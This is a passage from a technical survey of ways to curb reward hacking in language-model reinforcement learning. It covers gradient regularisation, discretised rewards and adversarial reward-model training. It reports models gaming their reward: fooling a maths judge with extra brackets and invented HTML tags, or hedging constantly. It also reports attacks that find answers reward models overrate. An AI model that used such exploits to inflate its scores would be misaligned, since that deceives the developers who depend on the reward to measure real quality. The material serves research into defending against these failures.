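Limiting the slope makes it unlikely that two nearby outputs have very different scores. The limit is useful only if β is small, which means the proxy must already be fairly smooth. For the ripple proxy, with outputs spread by a standard deviation of 0.005, the proof cannot rule out slopes below about 74. That proxy's slope never exceeds 16 between −3 and 3, so the proof would not restrict it in that range.

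The last step concerns accuracy. Assume that the true reward has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that two outputs within a distance δ differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the proxy scores them more than $K$ apart, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, the true probability that a judge prefers the higher-scored output is then at most $\sigma(L\delta)$, while the proxy predicts more than $\sigma(K)$. The extra loss on a pair is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is at least twice the square of their difference. Averaging over pairs gives

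$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that two outputs sampled for the same prompt violate the limit.

With $K = 2$ and $L\delta = 0.5$, the two probabilities are 0.881 and 0.622, so each violating pair adds at least 0.133 to the loss. If 10% of pairs are violating, the excess loss is at least about 0.013, which is small compared with the loss of 0.693 for a reward model that always predicts 50%.

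More importantly, this is only a lower bound on the loss. Many violations prove that the proxy is inaccurate, but the loss can still be large when there are no violations and the bound is zero. Gradient regularisation could at best remove errors of this one kind.

### Is the true reward Lipschitz?

Several of the proof's assumptions don't hold for text. A language model's outputs are sequences of tokens, so they don't vary by Gaussian noise around an average. Smoothness and the Lipschitz condition also require a distance between outputs, and text has no obvious one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest measuring distance in a space that captures meaning, such as the language model's hidden states.

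The argument depends heavily on the choice of distance. Suppose the distance is the number of tokens that differ, and the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The true reward then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because two different answers are always at least one token apart. The same bound holds for any proxy that ranges from 0 to 1, so the argument could never be used to show that such a proxy is wrong. If the distance instead places "42" and "43" very close together, a correct answer can be very close to a wrong one. The true reward then jumps between them, and an accurate proxy should jump too. The argument only works with a distance that ignores superficial changes such as formatting but still separates right answers from wrong ones, and anyone who had such a distance would be close to having a good reward model.

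Ackermann and colleagues raise a similar objection themselves. They say one could argue that the true reward in a reasoning task should be nonzero only for a unique answer in a specific format, which would violate continuity.

They also concede that a proxy's flat peak can be wrong. If it is, as with the bump proxy, gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking, and the gradient's length could mislead a developer who monitored it for signs of trouble. They did not see this in their experiments and say they know of no proxy reward with such a peak.

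In language models, flatness can arise simply because the model nearly always gives the same kind of output. Suppose a model with one weight θ produces an exploit with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ and otherwise gives an honest answer, which the proxy scores Δ lower. The policy gradient is $\Delta\,p(1-p)$, which is $0.25\Delta$ when the model uses the exploit half the time and about $0.01\Delta$ when it does so 99% of the time. A penalty on gradient size therefore slows the model's initial adoption of the exploit, but once $p$ passes one half, it pushes the model further towards the exploit because the gradient shrinks in that direction, so a developer would have to prevent the exploit early.

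### Reference resets on summarisation

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea without the explicit penalty. Stochastic gradient descent already favours flat regions to some extent, mostly late in training, after the reward has stopped rising. They exploited this with reference resets, an existing technique. The KL penalty normally compares the language model with its starting point, but with resets the current model becomes the new reference at intervals, usually every 200 updates in these experiments.

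The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A separate reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced human judges, both in labelling the training comparisons and in evaluating the results, which made the true reward measurable. The table shows how often this reward model rated the language model's summary above the human-written reference.

| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
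|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gave large gains in three cases and none in the fourth, where the ordinary KL penalty already did best.

Resets seem to do more than let the model move further. With a penalty of strength λ, the best model after $k$ rounds has probabilities proportional to $\pi_1(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\lambda}$, where $\pi_1$ is the starting model. A single round with the weaker penalty $\lambda/k$ has the same best model, so weakening the penalty should work equally well if extra movement were the only benefit. Ackermann and colleagues found that no fixed penalty matched the resets, and that gradually weakening the penalty helped but also fell short. They also compared a run at λ = 0.3 with resets and a run at λ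 = 0.06 without them, at the point where the two should have been equivalent. The proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was much higher with resets.

This comparison is at equal proxy reward, unlike those in the image experiments, and it is good evidence that resets reduce reward hacking on this task. It is weaker evidence that flatness is the reason, because resets also keep the model close to the good outputs it found in the previous round. The paper uses this effect to explain why gradually weakening the penalty did worse.

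The direct evidence for flatness comes from a run with the 1B Pythia model. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, as did the sharpness in weight space (the largest fall in reward over 32 random changes to the weights) and the reward model's loss on the language model's current summaries. All three may have fallen together because the model was settling down, which could also explain the correlations reported for RSA-FT. The loss was also the raw Bradley–Terry loss rather than the excess loss used in the theory, so it depends partly on how hard the current pairs of summaries are to tell apart.

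### Gradient regularisation against the KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues then tested the explicit penalty, without any KL penalty, on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. The reward model learned from the choices of GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, between two answers at a time. GPT-4.1 nano later judged the trained language models' answers against reference answers, and the table gives the trained models' win rates.

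| Training of Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 6.4 percentage points for the 3B model and by less than 2 for the smaller ones. For the 1.5B model, the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times, including reward model training. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty every time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. It beat resets twice but lost to them, 40.2% to 42.4%, in the run with the most accurate reward model. Changing the reward model had a larger effect than changing the method, as gradient regularisation's win rate ranged from 28.3% to 40.2% across the three runs.

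The paper's main summarisation comparison doesn't include explicit gradient regularisation, but an appendix reports some runs using it with the 1B Pythia model, the best of which reached 58.4%. If this is the same win rate as in the main comparison, this method did worse than both the KL penalty (62.2%) and resets (78.1%), although the appendix runs may have been shorter.

These runs also tested the shortcut of reusing answers. The theory calls for sampling new answers from the shifted model, which gave at best 53.0%. Reweighting the old answers to correct for the shift gave at best 54.6%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the poor result for new answers to a noisier gradient. With one run per setting, the differences could be due to chance, but they give some reason to doubt the theory's explanation of why the method works.

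With a strong enough gradient penalty, the reward model's loss on a 0.5B Qwen model's summaries fell below its value at the start of training. Neither the KL penalty nor resets achieved this.

### Fooling a judge in mathematics

The largest effects appear on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. One reward checked the final answer with a rule. For the other, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters read the problem, the correct solution and the student model's answer, then scored the answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Both also rewarded formatting. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, with standard deviations over three runs for the smaller model.

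| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 72.9 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 ± 1.0 | 75.7 | 41.0 ± 2.8 | 67.8 |

When trained against the judge with no penalty, the 1.5B model became worse at mathematics than before training. In the same setup, the 0.5B model's judge scores rose sharply while its accuracy peaked early, and it learned to inflate its scores with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. Gradient regularisation largely prevented this and beat the KL penalty by 12 to 17 points.

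The KL penalty might have done better with more tuning. Ackermann and colleagues reused the strengths of both the KL penalty and gradient regularisation from the earlier experiments, but for gradient regularisation they also tried two learning rates and kept the better one. The 1.5B results come from single runs.

In the run with the 0.5B model, the policy gradient grew larger as the hacking began. Ackermann and colleagues take this as a sign of a sharp peak. In the one-weight example, the gradient would also grow during any quick switch to a behaviour with a much higher score, whether that behaviour was good or bad. The gradient in the 0.5B run also grew after every reference reset, when the summariser was improving fastest.

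The paper describes a milder form of hacking with the rule-based reward, in which the model trained without a penalty focused on formatting at the expense of accuracy. The reward encouraged this because its formatting terms add up to as much as 3 points, while a correct answer earns 2.

On MATH, a harder set of problems, gradient regularisation raised a 1.5B model's accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without it, accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between updates 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as the model hacking the reward by focusing on easy questions. But accuracy fell in all four harder groups, and the model trained with gradient regularisation was more accurate even on the easiest, so the unregularised run may instead have been less stable.

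Using a better judge is an alternative to improving the training method. A 0.5B student trained with gradient regularisation and the 1.5B judge did about as well as one trained without regularisation but with a 4B judge, and the runs took 84 and 88 minutes respectively. None of the language models trained in the experiments had more than 3 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. A larger model might find exploits that these did not.

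### Criticism and another possible explanation

By October 2026 other researchers had discussed gradient regularisation, but apparently nobody had published an independent replication. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) objects that gradient regularisation controls the smoothness or size of updates without keeping them in directions that help with the task. The paper's method instead projects each update onto a trusted path.

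*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a more general limit for rewards that simply accept or reject an answer. Suppose the checker accepts two answers, one correct and the other an exploit. If the two swapped roles, everything recorded during training would be the same, including the checker's verdicts. Any method that relies on this record alone would make the same update in both cases, so an update that made the exploit rarer in one case would make the correct answer rarer in the other. No such method can therefore guarantee fewer exploits without a loss of correct answers, and Moya and colleagues say this applies to regularisation.

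This is consistent with the theory behind gradient regularisation, which brings in outside information by assuming that the true reward is Lipschitz. Any guarantee therefore depends on how well that assumption holds.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) support the complaint that KL penalties can hold a model back. They trained a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits under a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per question. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, ordinary training made these errors rarer. A strong KL penalty stopped that improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

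Their measurements suggest another reason why gradient regularisation might work. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 questions, the gradients that made it more likely on different questions partly lined up, with an average cosine of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for correct answers. If these gradients all had length 1, their average over the 64 questions would have a squared length of about 0.30 for the shared wrong answer and 0.05 for the correct ones. A penalty on the squared gradient would therefore be about six times as large for learning a trick that works everywhere as for learning the individual answers. The brackets and tags that fooled the judge look like such a trick. This explanation doesn't require a distance between texts or a Lipschitz condition, but Li and colleagues did not test gradient regularisation, and learning a useful general skill might line up gradients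 in the same way.

Whether exploits are sharper than honest solutions remains open. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, doubts it, arguing that reward hacking isn't a natural category for the model, so there is no reason to expect it to be especially sensitive to changes in the weights. The discussion also suggests testing this directly by measuring the reward around solutions that hack it and comparing it with the reward elsewhere. Applying the sharpness measure from the summarisation experiments to an honest model and a hacking model with the same proxy reward would be enough.

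## Replacing continuous reward scores with discrete levels

Gradient regularisation steers training towards regions where the expected reward is flat. A developer can also flatten the reward itself by giving answers with similar scores exactly the same reward. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this because a question often has many equally good answers, while a continuous score almost never produces a tie. A language model trained on such scores can learn from score differences that are unrelated to quality.

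### Equally good answers with unequal scores

One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers name someone who won an event that year, so all six deserve the same reward. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gives Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although Farah won the men's doubles. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, a judge would prefer Farah's name to Djokovic's less than once in 60 million comparisons. Jack Sock, who didn't win an event that year, gets −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

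Viswanathan and colleagues measure a reward model $r$ in two ways. If $u$ is true quality and ε is a difference in score too small to count, they define

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b)+\epsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\big), \qquad S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a)-r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\big).$$

Discriminative ability, $D$, is the share of unequal pairs in which the better answer scores clearly higher. Specificity, $S$, is the share of equal-quality pairs that count as ties, and $1-S$ is the model's oversensitivity. The Wimbledon example has 12 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and 16 pairs of equal quality. With a tolerance of 0.008, the reward model ArmoRM scores the right answer clearly higher in 7 of the 12 unequal pairs and ties 3 of the 16 equal ones, so its discriminative ability is 58% and its specificity is 19%. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability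 of 83% and a specificity of 25%.

Most benchmarks are built on the assumption that one answer is always better, so they measure how well a reward model tells better answers from worse ones. They hardly test specificity, which is whether the model avoids ranking one answer above another when both are equally good. The best reward models score 94% on RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2, two standard benchmarks.

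Random errors would largely average out during training, but many of these differences are systematic. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular models. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, for example, training consistently pushes the language model towards longer answers.

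GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so it can exaggerate such preferences, just as it can exaggerate small errors in image scores. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, GRPO makes no update from them.

### What an ideal threshold would gain

Suppose that true quality comes in whole-number levels and that the reward model computes

$$r = su + d + \eta,$$

where $s$ is the gap in score between neighbouring levels, $d$ is a constant and the error η is uniform between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. Measure scores in units of $s$. The difference between two independent errors then has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1.

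For two answers one level apart, the difference in score is 1 plus the difference between the errors. It is no larger than ε with probability $\epsilon^2/2$. For two equally good answers, the scores differ by more than ε with probability $(1-\epsilon)^2$. Therefore

$$D(\epsilon) = 1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2-\epsilon).$$

With no tolerance, this reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly but never recognises a tie. Increasing the tolerance ε raises specificity $S$ and lowers discriminative ability $D$. Their average is $\tfrac12+\epsilon-\tfrac34\epsilon^2$, which peaks at 5/6 when ε = 2/3, where $D$ is 7/9 and $S$ is 8/9. If quality has only two levels, a threshold halfway between them makes both measures equal 1, because no error is large enough to move an answer's score across it.

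This result depends heavily on quality having a few distinct levels. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people can perceive only limited differences between answers. That is plausible for a factual question, but less so for an essay, which can be slightly better or worse in many ways. If quality varies continuously, a threshold discards real information. The proof also assumes that errors are smaller than half the gap between levels and have the same spread at every level.

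The right place for the threshold varies from prompt to prompt, and a badly placed threshold can make the problem worse. A threshold at a distance $t$ from the centre of a level, in units of $s$, splits a share $\max(0, \tfrac12-2t^2)$ of the equally good pairs at that level. A threshold through the middle therefore splits half of them. If the two rewards are one unit apart, this raises the average spurious difference within that level from 1/3 to 1/2.

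Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse Gaussian errors, which can be large enough to put answers on the wrong side of a threshold. When the gap between two levels is twice the standard deviation of the error, the continuous score ranks 92% of unequal pairs correctly, but a midpoint threshold ranks only 71% correctly. Most of the lost pairs become ties, and the share ranked the wrong way round falls from 8% to 2.5%. The threshold's specificity is 73%. They prove that the average of specificity and the share of unequal pairs ranked correctly is higher with the midpoint threshold for every tolerance below one level, although the guaranteed advantage shrinks towards zero as the errors become small compared with the gap.

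Discretisation does not remove errors larger than the gap between levels. Rounding the bump proxy to whole numbers turns its slope into steps that still rise to the false peak near 2.72. Rounding does remove most of the ripple, because a change of 0.01 rarely alters the nearest whole number.

### Grouping scores with dropout

Nobody knows where the levels are, so the algorithm estimates them from a batch of answers to the same prompt. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, scoring each answer several times with a random part of the reward model switched off each time. Viswanathan and colleagues use four passes and switch off 2% of the units in each. The standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma_i$, estimates the reward model's uncertainty about answer $i$.

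The algorithm then treats the scores as independent and normally distributed. For two answers whose scores differ by $m$, the probability that their rewards lie within Δ of each other is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-m}{v}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-m}{v}\right), \qquad v=\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2},$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A clustering procedure merges answers into groups in which every pair has a probability above a limit $p^*$. Each group receives a whole number as its reward, in order of its average score. The method needs no retraining of the reward model and lengthened GRPO training by about 15%.

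For the two Skywork models, Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 and $p^*$ to 0.8, after tuning on 13 handwritten prompts. Two answers that score 8 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a probability of 0.92, which is above $p^*$, so they can share a group. If the standard deviations are 5, the probability drops to 0.61 and the algorithm keeps the answers apart. Greater uncertainty therefore makes grouping less likely, which is odd for a method meant to ignore unreliable differences. Answers more than Δ apart can't be grouped however uncertain their scores are, because their probability never exceeds one half and $p^*$ was at least 0.6 in every setting. Δ must therefore determine most of the grouping, and a fixed tolerance without dropout might work about as well.

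An ablation is consistent with this, since using 3, 4, 8 or 12 dropout passes made almost no difference. But the ablation is hard to interpret because its average for Skywork V1 at the default setting is 70.9, compared with 74.9 in the main results and 70.8 with no grouping.

A large Δ can also merge right answers with wrong ones. On the Wimbledon question, if the dropout variance is small, Farah is grouped with Sock and Martina Hingis, neither of whom won.

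### Prompts with several right answers

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested the method on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, where each prompt can have several right answers and has at least three wrong ones. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance to 10% of the spread. The table gives percentages before and after grouping, along with the benchmark's own score.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | Benchmark's score |
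|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

For all four models, the average rises but the benchmark's own score falls. The benchmark gives a weight of 0.6 to whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and 0.4 to whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Viswanathan and colleagues object that a model can score well on this benchmark while being quite oversensitive. They are right, but this doesn't account for the losses. After grouping, GRM put every right answer above every wrong one for only 35% of prompts, down from 83%. An equal-weighted average can't show whether the trade is worthwhile,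 because that depends on how much harm a spurious difference does compared with a missed real one.

Simpler methods did worse on the new average. Splitting each batch at its median score gave 62–64% for every model, because the median often separates equally good answers. Averaging four dropout scores didn't improve on the original scores either.

### Training on discretised rewards

In the clearest demonstration, Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately trained flawed reward models. Most of the training data consisted of pairs of answers in which only one followed the instructions. The rest, 10% in one version and 20% in the other, consisted of pairs of equally correct answers in which the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

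Training a language model directly on the score improved correctness at first and then reduced it. In the 20% version, the model came to hedge constantly. By step 112 it answered a riddle by repeating "possibly", whereas the model trained on discretised rewards had settled on a plain answer, a casino, by step 64. Discretisation allowed a little hedging and preserved correctness. Clipping extreme scores worked well in the 10% version but failed badly in the 20% version.

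This experiment fits the theory closely because the flaw was mostly a preference between equally correct answers. Ordinary reward models are a harder test of the theory. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, using each of the four reward models at two strengths of KL penalty, with three runs per setting. They tested the model on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH. Before training, it scored 77.5 on IFEval, 77.3 on GSM8K and 47.2 on MATH.

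Of the 24 comparisons, discretised rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10, and the paper counts the other 14 as level. The MATH results show how uneven the benefits were:

| Reward model | Weak KL penalty: continuous | Weak: discrete | Strong KL penalty: continuous | Strong: discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
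| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Discretisation helped most with ArmoRM, where training on the continuous score often ruined the model. It prevented much of this damage, but all four models trained with ArmoRM still ended below their starting score of 47.2. With Skywork V2, discretised rewards gave a lower average than continuous ones under both penalties. One run under the strong penalty failed because the model answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The paper treats this 18-point drop as a tie because results varied widely between runs.

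With three runs per setting, a single lead of one standard deviation is weak evidence. Ten such leads are harder to explain by chance, but the paper's count of no losses is generous. With Skywork V2 under the weak penalty, the drop of 2.3 points was larger than either standard deviation, and the paper counts it as a tie only because the two ranges overlap. All the training experiments used one language model and one algorithm, so how far the result generalises is unknown.

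### What a stepwise score gives up

A stepwise score has a zero input gradient almost everywhere, so it can't guide an image generator or train one by backpropagation. It can still train a language model through policy gradients. A developer could use the gradient of the original continuous score instead, but that would bring back the score differences within each level that discretisation removed.

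Discretisation also discards useful information. An answer slightly better than others in its group receives the same reward, so the language model isn't rewarded for small improvements that fall short of the next level. Numbering the groups also removes the size of the gaps between them. Groups with average scores of −2, −15 and −50 receive evenly spaced rewards, although the gap between the lower two is much larger than the gap between the upper two. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discretisation may slow learning and limit how good the model becomes.

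### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Theory gives a reason to expect slower learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if the scores a reward model gives to a language model's own answers to a prompt have low variance, the expected reward is nearly flat as a function of the language model's weights, however accurately the reward model ranks the answers.

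The reason is easiest to see if each possible answer $y$ has its own adjustable logit $z_y$ and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities $\pi(y)$. If $\bar r$ is the average reward, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

For a softmax policy $\pi$, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the logits has squared length $\sum_y \pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$, where $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$ and $\bar r$ is the mean reward. Because no probability exceeds 1, this is at most the reward variance, $\sum_y \pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)^2$. Suppose a model gives a good answer and a bad one equally often. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 put them in the same order as rewards of 1 and 0, but the gradient is a hundred times shorter.

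Razin and colleagues show that a small gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins, because the higher derivatives shrink along with the variance. For an ordinary language model, the time needed to raise any reward, including the true reward, by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

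Rescaling isn't an easy fix. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper on the same effect, explains that Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with little reward variance still contribute almost nothing. Multiplying every reward by a constant enlarges the gradient and the sampling noise equally, and Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it didn't change their results. GRPO rescales each prompt separately by dividing by the standard deviation, but this also enlarges the noise along with the gradient.

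In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B by policy gradient and used ArmoRM as the true reward. They compared learned reward models with a version of the true reward that kept its ranking but compressed its scores. The compressed version had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. The learned models ranked only 59–66% of the language model's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. Training with the compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, a learned model even worked better than the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned model and could fall because of reward hacking.

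Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters. Variance between answers of different quality helps, while variance between equally good answers does harm. The simple softmax model supports them. Under small gradient steps with no KL penalty, average true quality $\bar u$ initially rises at a rate of

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(u(y)-\bar u\big)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

Errors unrelated to quality increase the reward variance but, on average, add nothing to this sum. Removing them slows the rise of the proxy reward but not of the true reward. This is consistent with the theorem, under which low variance makes learning slow but high variance doesn't necessarily make it useful.

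One result from Razin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model they tested and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a higher true reward. Their main experiment can't settle the question, because it treats every small difference in ArmoRM's scores as a real difference in quality, and ArmoRM had the lowest specificity of the four models in the Ties test.

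Even an ideal threshold leaves little to learn from when good answers are rare. With uniform errors and equal numbers of good and bad answers, it removes a quarter of the reward variance. If only one answer in 20 is good, it removes 64%, and two thirds of groups of eight contain no good answer, so GRPO learns nothing from them. A continuous score would produce an update from those groups, but the update would follow spurious differences unless some of the bad answers really were closer to being right.

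*ReDit* (2025) does the opposite and adds random noise to rewards that are already discrete. After 1,000 training steps on GSM8K, a Qwen2.5-7B model reached 89.16% accuracy with the noise and 85.70% without it. *ReDit* attributes the gain to broader exploration and steadier gradients, which otherwise vanished at some steps and exploded at others. The noise makes equally good answers score differently, which Viswanathan and colleagues set out to prevent. But fresh random noise favours no particular kind of answer, so a language model can't learn to exploit it the way it can exploit a preference for hedging.

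## Training reward models on the outputs that exploit them

An optimiser can still find a reward model's large errors after similar scores are grouped or random noise is added. A developer can instead search for badly overrated answers in advance and train the reward model to give them low scores. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called Adv-RM. Conservative objective models also train on points that an optimiser finds, but they lower the scores of all of them, while Adv-RM looks for a sign that the score is wrong.

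### Answers that two reward models disagree about

Reward models trained on similar data mostly agree about ordinary answers but may disagree about answers unlike that data, so disagreement can be a sign that an answer exploits one of them. Adv-RM uses a policy gradient to train a separate language model, the attacker, to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and another reward model scores very low. A filter keeps only the answers that have an above-average target score and cause unusually large disagreement between the two models.

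Bukharin and colleagues pair each remaining answer with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, one that the target reward model rates above average, and label the ordinary answer as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded.

Nobody checks the new labels by hand, which saves money. But if the target was right about an answer and the other reward model was wrong, the new comparison trains the target to reject a good answer. How well the method works therefore depends on how often the disputed answers are bad.

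### How often the attack succeeded

Bukharin and colleagues first tested this in a synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. They used it to relabel a preference dataset, then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on its labels. The target and the other reward model differed only in the order of their training data.

An attack succeeds if the target scores one answer higher but the true reward is higher for the other. Two similar answers can meet this test by chance, so a stricter version requires the target's score to be above average and the true reward to be at least 1.96 standard deviations below the average for ordinary answers. The paper calls this the bottom 5%, although for a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%.

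Adv-RM passed the stricter test on 93% of training prompts and on every test prompt. Replacing words with synonyms never passed it. A language model trained against the target for three times the best number of steps passed on only 1% of test prompts, because most of its answers were still decent, with quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore finds much worse errors than ordinary training had reached by that point, so correcting them might not help ordinary training.

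In an ablation, dropping the filter reduced the strict success rate from 93% to 73%, and giving the two reward models equal weight reduced it to 16%. Removing the requirement that the target give the answer a high score reduced the rate to zero, probably because the attacker could then meet its objective with text that both reward models scored low.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading public reward models. Four people, who didn't know which method had produced each answer, judged 50 samples per method, and two language models judged answers to 128 prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks each judge considered successful.

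| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

By human judgement, the simpler attacks succeeded 13–24% of the time. Adv-RM's low figure of 24% comes from a Llama model judging attacks on a Llama-based reward model, so the two may miss the same flaws. For the two Nemotron models, people did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks, so labelling every attack answer as rejected would add a fair number of doubtful comparisons.

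Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. Attacks didn't transfer between the two Nemotron models. This was partly by design, because the attack on the 340B model used the 70B model to provide the low scores.

### Longer training before hacking begins

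Bukharin and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by policy gradient against the repaired reward models. In the synthetic setting, the final true reward was at least as high as with any alternative, and there was little reward hacking. The peak true reward during training was only slightly higher than with a conventional reward model, so a developer using a conventional model would lose little by stopping at that peak. Outside a synthetic setting, the peak is hard to identify, as it is in plain gradient ascent on designs.

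In the other setting, the reward models were trained on human preferences, and language models and a larger reward model judged the results. With a conventional reward model, the language model performed best after about 80 steps. With Adv-RM, it stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with the conventional one (three times, according to the paper's introduction). This suggests that two rounds of Adv-RM delay reward hacking but don't prevent it.

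About 1,000 adversarial comparisons worked best, and adding more made the trained language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacker's answers because they are too alike. A simpler method called RRM, which adds comparisons with random answers to other prompts, was a strong competitor, although training with it was less stable. The retrained reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

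### Finding failures by guided decoding

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that needs only one reward model and doesn't train an attacker against it. At each token, REFORM uses the reward model to steer a language model that usually writes good answers towards likely tokens that lower the score. The result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. When a language model has learned the opposite preferences, steering it towards high scores gives bad answers that the reward model overrates.

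REFORM does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. It keeps only the variants that reverse the ranking, then adds them to the training data with the correct label. In the experiments, 5% is about 2,100 pairs for one safety dataset and 3,800 for the other.

Finding good answers that the reward model underrates matters because an optimiser never moves towards them, so they won't show up as reward hacking. Adv-RM searches only for bad answers that the reward model overrates. Random changes and prompts based on known attributes found these about as well as REFORM did, but largely failed to find underrated good answers.

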